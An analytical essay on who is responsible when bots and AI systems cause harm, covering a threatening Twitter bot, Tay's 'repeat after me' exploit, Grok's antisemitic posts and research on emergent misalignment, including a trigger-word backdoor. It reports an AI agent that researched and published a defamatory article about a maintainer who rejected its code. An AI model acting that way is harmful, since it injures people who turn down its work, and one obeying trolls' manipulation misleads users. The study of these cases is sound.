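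Slate's writer also feared that a stalker could get around laws against threats and harassment, which apply to people, by leaving the harassing to a program. David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer interviewed by Motherboard, would ask what the person behind the bot intended, whether they should have imagined the trouble, and whether they were reckless or wilfully blind. The loophole therefore seems smaller than the writer feared, because a stalker who builds a bot to frighten someone intends the fear, even if the program picks the words. Criminal law may instead fail to reach people who meant no harm and were only careless.

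### The owner, the programmer and the platform

Van der Goot, the bot's owner, tweeted with some surprise that he was "apparently" responsible, because the bot ran under his name and used his words. Hertling did not know who, if anyone, should be responsible. Naked Security guessed that it would be whoever programmed the bot.

When Hill asked Calo the same question, Calo first answered "I don't know". In the extract published as Stanford CIS's *Who do we blame when a robot threatens to kill people?*, Calo then suggested that the law would probably look at the person who put the technology into play rather than the builder of a general-purpose tool. Calo said that in criminal law you can't go after the breeder of a dangerous dog, only "the person who lets it loose".

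This seems right for Hertling. Van der Goot supplied the archive, ran the account and could stop it at any time, while Hertling had written a tool that would work with anybody's tweets. But the comparison is harsh on van der Goot, because people know what a dangerous dog may do, and nothing in the reports suggests that this bot had threatened anyone before. There is also a practical reason to expect something of programmers, even if they commit no crime: a programmer who adds a word filter to a tool does it once for everyone who uses the tool, including owners who would never have thought of it.

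Twitter could see more of the problem than any single bot owner. An owner may go two years before a bot makes a threat, but a platform with thousands of bots would see threats every day. Hertling suggested that platforms let bots identify themselves clearly, so that people, including the police, could ignore what they say. A label might well have spared van der Goot the visit, but it would also help someone who wanted to make a real threat and blame a program. Techdirt pointed out that the police could easily have suspected van der Goot of doing that.

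No one was prosecuted, so no court had to choose between them. Fraser could imagine Canadian police making the same request but doubted they could get a court to order the bot's removal.

### A bot that bought ecstasy

Some coverage compared the bot with the Random Darknet Shopper, a work by the Swiss art duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik (Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo). According to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping*, the program had $100 a week in bitcoin to spend on random goods from the darknet, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities. The artists had the goods sent to a gallery in St. Gallen. After three months the purchases included ten ecstasy tablets, and the public prosecutor seized the work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed. Vice counted one drug purchase among 13, although Splinter wrote that the bot "mainly bought drugs".

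The bot used the same method as Kazemi's Amazon bot, but in a different shop. The artists chose that shop, which made an illegal purchase quite likely. Even if only one listing in twenty were for drugs, 13 random purchases would include some about half the time. The artists didn't claim that the tablets were a surprise, and they said they took responsibility for what the bot did, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

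They escaped prosecution for a different reason. The Independent's *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities* reports that the prosecutor accepted possessing the ecstasy as a reasonable way to start a public debate about the questions the exhibition raised. The authorities destroyed the tablets and returned everything else. TechRadar's *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online* quotes a police spokesperson, who added that the artists had never meant to sell or take the drugs. So the artists' intentions did matter, even though a program had made the purchase. The prosecutor did not have to decide whether a program's random choice excuses its owner.

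### An agent with a task

A more recent case involved a program that was working towards a goal. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer on its own. The model reads its instructions and the latest results, chooses an action, such as posting a comment, and then reads the outcome.

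Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in every contribution, so the rejection was routine. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched through his past contributions and personal information and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The article mixed real details with invented ones. The agent later posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

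The operator came forward anonymously some days later. According to the statement reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent's main task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had also told it to blog frequently, and usually answered its reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* prints the file that set the agent's personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". It also allows the agent to edit the file, so the operator may not have written every line.

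It is not certain that the agent acted alone. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that an operator could just as easily tell it to. Shambaugh later found that the article had appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This is good evidence that software carried out most of the activity, but it does not rule out a single instruction from a person in the eighth hour. Shambaugh came to believe the operator, but if the operator was lying, the episode was misuse.

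If the operator was telling the truth, the article is a much better example of emergent behaviour than the Amsterdam tweet. It resulted from a combination of the instructions, the model, the open web and a maintainer's refusal, none of which alone specified an attack on Shambaugh. Van der Goot's bot would have been about as likely to produce a threat on any other day, whatever anyone had done to it, but the agent's article was a response to a rejection and would not have been written if matplotlib had accepted the code. An estimate such as one in 20,000 therefore means little for the agent, because the odds depend on how often people obstruct it.

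The agent also selected its material to make a case. A program that can look up its target and build an argument is more likely to persuade people than random fragments, which may frighten someone by accident. According to The Decoder, about a quarter of those who commented on the dispute took the agent's side. A list of forbidden words would have done little to stop it, since words like "insecurity" and "prejudice" are ordinary.

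All this makes the operator look worse, though it doesn't give the program a guilty mind in law. Van der Goot gave the bot old tweets and no purpose, whereas Rathbun's operator gave the agent a task, a blog and instructions not to back down, and told it not to ask before replying. A public quarrel with a maintainer was a fairly likely result, though a researched attack on a named person was not. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, and has not explained why.

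The police could find van der Goot because the bot ran under its owner's name. Shambaugh could identify the agent's account but not the person behind it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that some arrangements of people and software make accountability impossible unless the arrangement itself changes. If OpenClaw agents had to carry a traceable record of who runs them, which would be a fairly modest change, Shambaugh would not have needed to ask the operator to come forward.

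## Tay: a chatbot that learned from its users

Tay looks like a better candidate than the Amsterdam bot for behaviour that emerges between a system and its users. The Amsterdam bot took almost no input from its readers, whereas Tay spent its short time online replying to strangers, many of whom wanted it to post something vile. There is plenty of evidence that Tay posted racist messages, but much less evidence that Twitter users taught it to do so in less than a day, as the usual account claims.

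### Sixteen hours online

Microsoft gave Tay the personality of a young American woman and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24, who could chat with it on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its first tweet, on the morning of 23 March 2016, was "hellooooooo world!!!" (Neff and Nagy, *Talking to Bots*, 2016).

At 11:00 that day a thread about Tay appeared on /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, described what happened next in a post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). For some hours people baited the bot more or less at random and got little beyond a few laughs. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/.

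Tay stopped tweeting that night with a message about needing sleep. The Drum gives the time as 4.20am GMT, which was 12.20am on the American east coast and fits the usual figure of sixteen hours online. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) counted more than 96,000 tweets, or about a hundred a minute. Neff and Nagy's lower figure of 93,000 dates from late April, after Microsoft had deleted some tweets. Thomas does not give a time zone for the 4chan posts. Tay stayed online for almost seven and a half hours after the instructions appeared if the times are Eastern, or almost four and a half if they are Pacific.

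Microsoft apologised on the Friday and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Tay returned the following Wednesday, 30 March, and posted rapidly. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* mentions tweets about drugs. Microsoft said it had put the bot online by accident during testing (Fortune, 2016), and the account soon went private.

### What Microsoft disclosed about the design

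Microsoft built Tay from public data that it had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians, according to Tay's web page, as reported in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* lists a user's nickname, gender, favourite food and relationship status among the details Tay tracked.

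Reports disagree about the safeguards. Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) concluded that the developers had not filtered Tay's words at all. But Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. It also had prepared answers on a few dangerous subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions one about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold, and Thomas found another about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. These covered very little, and Tay still called one of Gamergate's main targets, the games developer Zoe Quinn, a whore. Chatbot makers usually stop their bots from repeating words like "Hitler" and "genocide", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft chatbot snafu shows our robot overlords aren't ready yet* (2016),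 but Microsoft apparently had not.

Microsoft did not disclose how Tay chose its replies, whether it kept learning after the launch, or whether one user's words could reach another user, so outsiders had to guess. Neff and Nagy describe a program that searched a store of past conversations, ranked the possible answers and posted the best one. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it "a search engine". But Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, thought it was probably a neural network that wrote its replies one word at a time.

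If Tay did search a store of past chats, it could have denied the Holocaust even if no one had ever given it any Holocaust denial. Suppose the store includes a chat about two film stars in which one person asked "Did the breakup happen?" and the other answered "It was made up". A user then asks Tay "Did the Holocaust happen?" The program compares this with every stored question and scores each by the share of words that match. The breakup question shares three of its four words with the new one, so it scores 0.75. If no other question scores higher, the program posts "It was made up".

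Now suppose the program also stores what users write to it, and someone fed it the Holocaust question with the same answer that afternoon. The score is 1 instead of 0.75, but the tweet is identical, so nobody could tell from it whether Tay had learned the answer that day or had it from the start. Microsoft could have found out by looking up the matching conversation and its date.

### Where the offensive posts came from

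Many of the worst posts came from the "repeat after me" command, which let anyone dictate a post to Tay. Business Insider thought that a call for genocide came from this command, and Neff and Nagy report that Tay repeated a white supremacist slogan, the "fourteen words", at a user's request. Tay also echoed people who had not used the command. According to IBTimes UK, many of Tay's most offensive replies repeated exactly what the user had just written. Ingram compared this with SmarterChild, an earlier chatbot that repeated people's statements to keep them talking.

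Thomas argued that the command was a fixed rule, probably one that programmers used in early development and forgot to remove. A follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), traces it to ALICE, a free chatbot with a published set of rules. The evidence is thin. When Thomas typed "repeat this" and some text into ALICE, it returned the text, but "repeat after me" produced only three dots. Any programmer could also have written the rule from scratch. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* says Thomas "proved" the point, although Thomas had no access to Tay's code and said so. Wikipedia's article says nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the command was built in or learned. A built-in rule seems more likely, because the command worked on whatever text people gave it.

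For the popular story that Tay learned racism from its users to be true, Tay had to do more than repeat what people said to it. Something one person told it had to come out later in a conversation with someone else. In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Scherer (2016), a lawyer who wrote about AI, says that this happened, with Tay first repeating what trolls said and soon producing similar things without prompting. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* gives the same sequence. But neither article traces an offensive tweet back to the user who supposedly taught it. The first version of Thomas's blog post said that repeated text had entered the material Tay drew on, but Thomas withdrew this claim after searching for examples and finding none.

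A chatbot can learn this way. Thomas quotes a programmer whose bot turned "casually racist" a day or two after its release. The programmer found in the logs that one abusive user was the source. Dennis Mortensen, head of a company that made a scheduling assistant, thought Tay probably fed its conversations back into its store, according to a Quartz article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. But he was reasoning from Microsoft's earlier work, and without Tay's logs nobody outside Microsoft could check his explanation.

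The remaining possibility is that the offensive material was in Tay's data before the launch. Smerity noticed that one of Tay's wittier replies copied a tweet from a month earlier word for word, so launch-day users can't have taught Tay that reply. Smerity believed that most of the replies that attracted attention were near copies of older posts, and that Tay may not have learned anything after its release. The article gives too few examples to establish that most were copies, but the copied tweet does show that Tay could repeat old data unchanged. If Tay relied on old posts, that would also explain why it seemed to have no settled opinions. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and posted "i love feminism now", as one would expect from a program drawing on thousands of people who disagree.

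The evidence is less clear for a tweet saying that the comedian Ricky Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay posted it in an otherwise dull conversation, after being asked whether Gervais was an atheist. Thomas, who found the thread, saw no "repeat after me" before the tweet and thought that the program had combined related words from a large body of text without understanding how they were related. Even if Thomas was right, that text could have been a year old or an hour old.

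The same gap affects the Holocaust tweet, which ended with an emoji of clapping hands. Wikipedia's article gives it as an example of a reply that did not depend on the repeat command. That leaves two possible sources: old data, or something a user had taught Tay, perhaps the same user in an earlier chat, since Tay was supposed to adapt to individuals. Newspapers mostly relied on screenshots, and Thomas warned that the trolls who made them may have left out earlier messages. Old data seems slightly more likely, because Smerity found a match with an old tweet and nobody has published a match with another user's message from that day, but this is weak evidence for a sentence of four ordinary words.

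### Microsoft's explanation

By the end of the week, Microsoft had given three explanations for the failure. In one statement, the company said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In another, quoted by eWeek, it blamed a "coordinated effort" by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave the fullest account on 25 March in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

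Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", studied Tay extensively with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. Once they were comfortable with the results, they wanted a larger audience, and Twitter seemed the logical place. Then, he wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee apologised and wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

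BBC's *Tay* (2016) pointed out that Lee did not identify the vulnerability. "Specific attack" describes the repeat command much better than it describes gradual learning. "Coordinated" is fair for the period after someone posted the instructions on 4chan, but less so for the hours of random baiting before it. Neither description covers the Gervais tweet, which Tay seems to have produced without any attack.

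According to Lee, the purpose of the testing was "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Volunteers who are deciding whether they enjoy talking to a chatbot have no particular reason to try to make it praise Hitler. Lee argued that no company can fully predict how people will misuse such a system without making mistakes, often in public. That is probably true of unusual misuse, but asking a chatbot to repeat a slur is one of the most obvious things to try.

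Lee's acceptance of responsibility earned Microsoft some credit from critics such as Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on AI ethics. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) contrasted the company with a researcher who had told a conference that he was not responsible for his Twitter bots. She still thought Microsoft should have known better, because others in the field already worked to a higher standard.

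### Why XiaoIce was a poor guide

Microsoft had reason to be confident because its chatbot XiaoIce was widely used in China. Lee wrote that it had about 40 million users there, while other reports give 20 million registered users, or 15 million on the social network Weibo. Business Insider's *Microsoft taught a computer to make 'chit chat'* explains that Microsoft had trained XiaoIce on every public Chinese message board and social media post it could get. Its developers wanted it to be good company rather than useful, and deliberately made it moody and unpredictable. Neff and Nagy report that it had held more than ten billion conversations.

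Lee's team knew that America would be different, but their question was whether Americans would find a similar bot "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". XiaoIce's record was good evidence about that but poor evidence about sabotage, because so many of its users had come for company, some of them after losing a job or a partner. Microsoft would have learned very little about 4chan from more conversations with people like that.

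Neff and Nagy note that the Chinese networks were also less public than Twitter, where anyone who got Tay to post something outrageous could show it to the world within seconds. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a Harvard student article, suggests that American protections for free speech explain the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because those protections restrict the government, and Microsoft could have blocked any word it liked. Chinese censorship may have mattered more, by making people and platforms more careful about political provocation.

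### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

Scherer thought the outcome "all but inevitable". Microsoft had advertised Tay as having "zero chill" and had put it on a network full of people who post racist remarks. Scherer was surprised that journalists mostly blamed the trolls rather than the designers, but had some sympathy for the designers. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations, and nobody can write them all down. Restrictions that stop a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones.

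Still, Scherer saw more serious problems with blaming the users. If a system learned its bad behaviour from thousands of small lessons, it may be impossible to find out who taught it what, and unfair to hold any one user responsible. Some users may not know that the system is learning from them. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. This argument is strongest for a system that did learn from a crowd. It is weaker for a "repeat after me" tweet, because one user wrote the words and the thread often shows who it was.

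Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) take a more demanding view in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and argue that it always has this kind of vulnerability. Because developers can't be confident about what it will do, they should expect surprises and prepare for them. In their words, "ignorance of a program’s future behavior is no excuse". Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had been publishing similar warnings since 2008. They want developers to control what such software first learns from, be open about what they don't know, and test and filter it more than ordinary software needs. They also want better regulation, including something like the ethics boards that review university experiments on people.

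This account of Tay assumes that it misbehaved because it learned, but the best-documented posts probably came from a fixed rule. The criticism that Microsoft should have anticipated unexpected behaviour applies to every program and doesn't tell an engineer what to fix.

Miller and colleagues give better practical advice, which is that people should have monitored Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours so that the public never saw the offensive tweets. Human review was feasible, although Smerity assumed that 96,000 tweets in a day left little room for it. At five seconds a tweet, reading them all would take about 133 hours, so nine people working throughout Tay's sixteen hours online could have approved each one before it went out. Tay would have replied more slowly, but Microsoft could easily have afforded the staff. Miller and colleagues also ask whether the company shut Tay down because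 its own staff had noticed the tweets or because the public had complained. Hours passed between the 4chan instructions and the shutdown, which suggests that nobody was watching very closely.

The best evidence that Microsoft could have foreseen the trouble is that similar things had happened before. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a bot. The bot learned from earlier conversations and also turned racist after the game became popular on Reddit. Ingram recalled that people had already hijacked a Coca-Cola bot. Zoe Quinn tweeted that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed, and Microsoft could have asked that about Twitter in 2016 without a theory of learning software.

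Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found that people commonly described it either as a victim that humanity had corrupted or as a threat, an early version of the machines in *Terminator*. Neff and Nagy think both views are wrong, because the first gives all the agency to people and the second gives it all to the machine. They propose "symbiotic agency", the idea that users and software act through each other, so that what a bot can do depends partly on what people imagine it is for. As an example, they point out that functionally similar code produced a pleasant companion in China and "a racist sociopath" in America.

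That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the users, because the training data, the personality and the platform changed too. A sample of what people tweeted about Tay also can't show what caused Tay's own tweets, and Neff and Nagy say they did not set out to explain that. Their broader point is sound, since neither the bot nor the trolls could have produced those tweets alone. But Microsoft is no less responsible, because a company that builds a bot to converse with people has all the more reason to consider who will talk to it.

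### Exploit or emergence

The posts Tay repeated on request were misuse of a feature rather than emergent behaviour. Users chose every word, and someone at Microsoft had probably written the rule that made Tay repeat them. A tester who typed "repeat after me" followed by a slur would have found the problem in a minute.

The Holocaust reply is a better example of emergence. As far as anyone knows, nobody wrote "It was made up" as Tay's answer to that question. The reply came from an interaction between a user's question and text that other people had written. No developer could read all that text, so the practical way to find out what Tay would answer was to ask it. That makes the reply weakly emergent in the practical sense, although the user may have been trying to get exactly such an answer. Tay would be a much clearer case if it had learned racism from one user and repeated it to the next,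 creating a feedback loop like the one between the two booksellers, but that part of the story has the least evidence.

If Tay's Holocaust denial came from data it had before the launch, Microsoft could have found the problem in advance by asking Tay a few hundred of the questions that trolls like to ask. If users taught it to Tay after the launch, Microsoft would have needed hostile testers and a version of Tay that learned from them, which is harder to arrange but not unusual.

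A court might argue about how broadly to describe the harm, but an engineer could usefully describe it as strangers getting Tay to post racist abuse. Microsoft had evidently considered something similar, because it had given Tay careful answers about Eric Garner and Gamergate. Someone at the company had listed subjects that users might raise to cause trouble, but the list apparently didn't include the Holocaust.

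## Small changes that alter a chatbot's behaviour broadly

Tay's offensive posts were replies to people, many of whom were trying to provoke it. A present-day chatbot's behaviour can also change because its company edits a few lines of text or trains it a little further, and this may affect how it responds on subjects that nobody at the company had in mind.

This follows from how developers build chatbots. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes medical textbooks and phone manuals, but also wartime propaganda and arguments between conspiracy theorists, and a model that predicts all of it well can continue any of it. The developer then steers the model towards useful answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A system prompt is a set of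 standing instructions that the software places before each conversation. The model continues from the instructions and the conversation together, with its parameters unchanged.

A chatbot uses the same parameters to answer questions about baseball, tax and genocide, so adjusting them for one subject can alter its answers on the others. An instruction to be blunt likewise applies to every question users ask.

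### Grok's posts in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and operates it on X, formerly Twitter. Grok replies publicly there when users tag it in a thread.

In May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. It also expressed scepticism that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, although The Independent reported that the chatbot called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable". xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

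That explanation fits the South African replies better than the Holocaust one. xAI said the change had told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The main evidence linking the change to the Holocaust reply comes from Grok itself, which attributed the reply to a "programming error" of 14 May and a rogue employee. *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’* says only that this was "presumably" the change xAI had already announced. A chatbot normally has no access to the records of its own updates, and Grok could have based its account on news about xAI's statement. The timing is consistent with a link, but the cause of the Holocaust reply remains uncertain.

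The July episode is much better documented. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler as the person to deal with supposed anti-white hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact reported that around 6pm Eastern time Grok began posting that its earlier messages had been an "unacceptable error". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI apologised that Saturday and explained that an update at about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. The update therefore ended at about 6pm Eastern on 8 July, consistent with PolitiFact's account.

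xAI said it had run experiments to find which of the instructions mattered. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate, the most engaging reply in a matching tone is more hate. By xAI's account, the instructions made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused.

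Days earlier, xAI had added a similar instruction to Grok's published system prompt, saying that the chatbot "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The company removed that line on the Tuesday of the Hitler posts, NPR reported, but later blamed the old instructions instead. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without access to the system.

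Musk gave different explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The same day, xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. These accounts conflict if each is meant to be the whole cause. But the instructions could not have produced praise of Hitler unless the model had learned from text containing it, and the same model had behaved differently before the update. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data.

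Within about a week, the posts had become input to the next version, Grok 4, creating a feedback loop between the two versions through the public web. Grok 4 had no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of both problems and the line xAI added to the system prompt, which requires answers to come from "independent analysis".

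In November Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" rather than mass murder. Deniers have long used this language, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. The post appeared on a Monday and was still visible on Wednesday evening, when it had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. DW reported that Grok later posted that the claim was wrong and that the post had been deleted. xAI does not seem to have published a technical explanation like the one in July. The Guardian reported that Grok had been replying beneath a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. This would fit its tendency to follow a thread, but that explanation is a guess.

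### Holocaust denial in French law

Article 24 bis of France's press law makes it a crime to publicly dispute the existence of the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal was set up to try. The version that the Constitutional Council reviewed in 2016 set a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. A man identified only as Vincent R. had argued that the article violated freedom of expression. The Council disagreed in *Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016), reasoning that denying these crimes itself incites racism and antisemitism. It added that the article allows historical debate and forbids only explicit or implicit denial and outrageous minimisation.

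The Auschwitz post easily fits that description, because it denies what the gas chambers were for. The reply in May is harder to classify, because it cast doubt on the number of victims but acknowledged and condemned the genocide. A court would have to decide whether that doubt amounted to outrageous minimisation.

The larger difficulty is finding someone who committed the offence, because the article punishes people who dispute the crimes and no person wrote the Auschwitz post. The Paris prosecutor's office had been investigating X since early 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithm. In November it added Grok's comments to the case and said it would analyse how the AI worked, according to the European Jewish Congress's *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*. Denial is only a small part of the inquiry, which also covers sexual deepfakes, child sexual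 abuse images and several data offences.

Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended. On 6 May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The suspected offences listed by the Parquet de Paris (2026) include disputing crimes against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". This wording describes Grok as a means of committing the offence, without identifying who used it.

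The prosecutor also asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation, a status for suspects that comes before any decision about a trial. If they ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In late August, Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, repeated the call for Musk's formal investigation in a book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). No court has ruled on anyone's guilt.

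X denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), it called the February search "staged" and the allegations "baseless". The Holocaust denial charge may depend on what the company's leaders knew. Quartz (2026) describes allegations that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to produce and circulate Holocaust denial. It would be hard to show that anyone knew of the Auschwitz post before it appeared, but easier to show that someone knew of it during the two days when a million people saw it. Leaving a post online is a decision, as it would have been for the owner of the Amsterdam bot.

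### What xAI chose and what nobody chose

The tone of Grok's replies in July was partly xAI's choice. Someone wrote the instruction that Grok was not afraid to offend, even if the old instructions returned by accident. Musk also wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing chatbot and "mechahitler", which suggests that he was trying to shift Grok's politics and went too far. A company that deliberately shifts a chatbot's behaviour can't call all the results of that shift accidental.

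There is no sign that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The praise came from the instructions, the threads Grok was replying to and the text it had learned from, combined. That makes the July posts emergent in the practical sense, and a clearer example than most of Tay's posts. They were also foreseeable, because xAI's own experiments found the harmful lines in the instructions within days. The same experiments would probably have found them before the update, at least if the testers had used hostile threads, and the trouble in May had given the company good reason to do so.

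In the May incident, somebody deliberately changed the prompt to affect replies about a political topic. If that change also caused the replies that cast doubt on the Holocaust, its effect on this neighbouring subject was unplanned. Too little is known about the cause of the November incident to say whether it was deliberate or accidental.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Outsiders could not vary Grok's components one at a time. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) did this with other models in *Emergent Misalignment*, which *Nature* published in revised form in January 2026. "Misaligned" here means acting against both the developer's intentions and people's interests.

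Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. For instance, a program might let a stranger read a database. They removed comments and variable names that gave the flaw away. None of the examples concerned politics, history or the treatment of people.

They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. When told that the user was bored, it sometimes suggested dangerous things to do with medicines. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30, and excluded answers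 with a coherence score below 50 so that gibberish would not count.

About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions chosen in advance, which is probably a better guide to everyday conversation.

The control conditions are the most informative part of the study:

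| What the model learned from | Misaligned answers to the selected questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | About 20% |
| Secure code for the same kinds of request | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user wanted for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | Almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Few |
| Insecure code only when a marker word appeared | About 50% with the marker, under 0.1% without it |

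The secure-code comparison rules out training on code in general as the cause. The security-class result is more surprising, because the assistant's code was the same as in the main experiment and only the user's request differed. So the effect depends on what the flawed code implies about someone who would hand it over without a warning, not on the code alone. The models trained to comply with harmful requests would help with almost anything but seldom volunteered hostile opinions, whereas the insecure-code models often still refused harmful requests. The model with the marker word would pass any test that did not include the marker.

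The rate varied widely between models. In the *Nature* version it reached about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, it was around 5%, and the small GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own training. Before publishing, they asked other safety researchers to judge a list of possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. Those ratings are good evidence that a developer in early 2025 would not have foreseen the effect, but they don't excuse a developer who fine-tunes a model today.

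### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and that fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that the model's output is a mixture of two writers, one careful and one malicious, with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the careful one. The careful writer supplies insecure code one time in ten and the malicious writer nine times in ten. Each insecure example is therefore nine times as likely to come from the malicious writer, and after *n* examples:

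odds of malicious to careful = 9ⁿ / 1,000

After three examples, the careful writer is still slightly more likely. After four, the odds are about 6.6 to 1 in favour of the malicious writer, who would also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as whom to invite to dinner. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, however, both writers will supply it nine times in ten, so the odds stay the same however many examples there are. Real training is much less tidy than this calculation, since it took thousands of examples and most answers stayed harmless.

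Researchers at OpenAI found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). They looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after bad fine-tuning. The pattern that best predicted misalignment was normally most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers, which is evidence that the pattern is a cause of misalignment and not just correlated with it. The researchers also found that further training on about 120 examples of secure code brought one model back to normal.

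In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why the model does not simply learn to write bad code and otherwise stay the same. They used bad medical advice instead of code. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured a general change in behaviour, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable.

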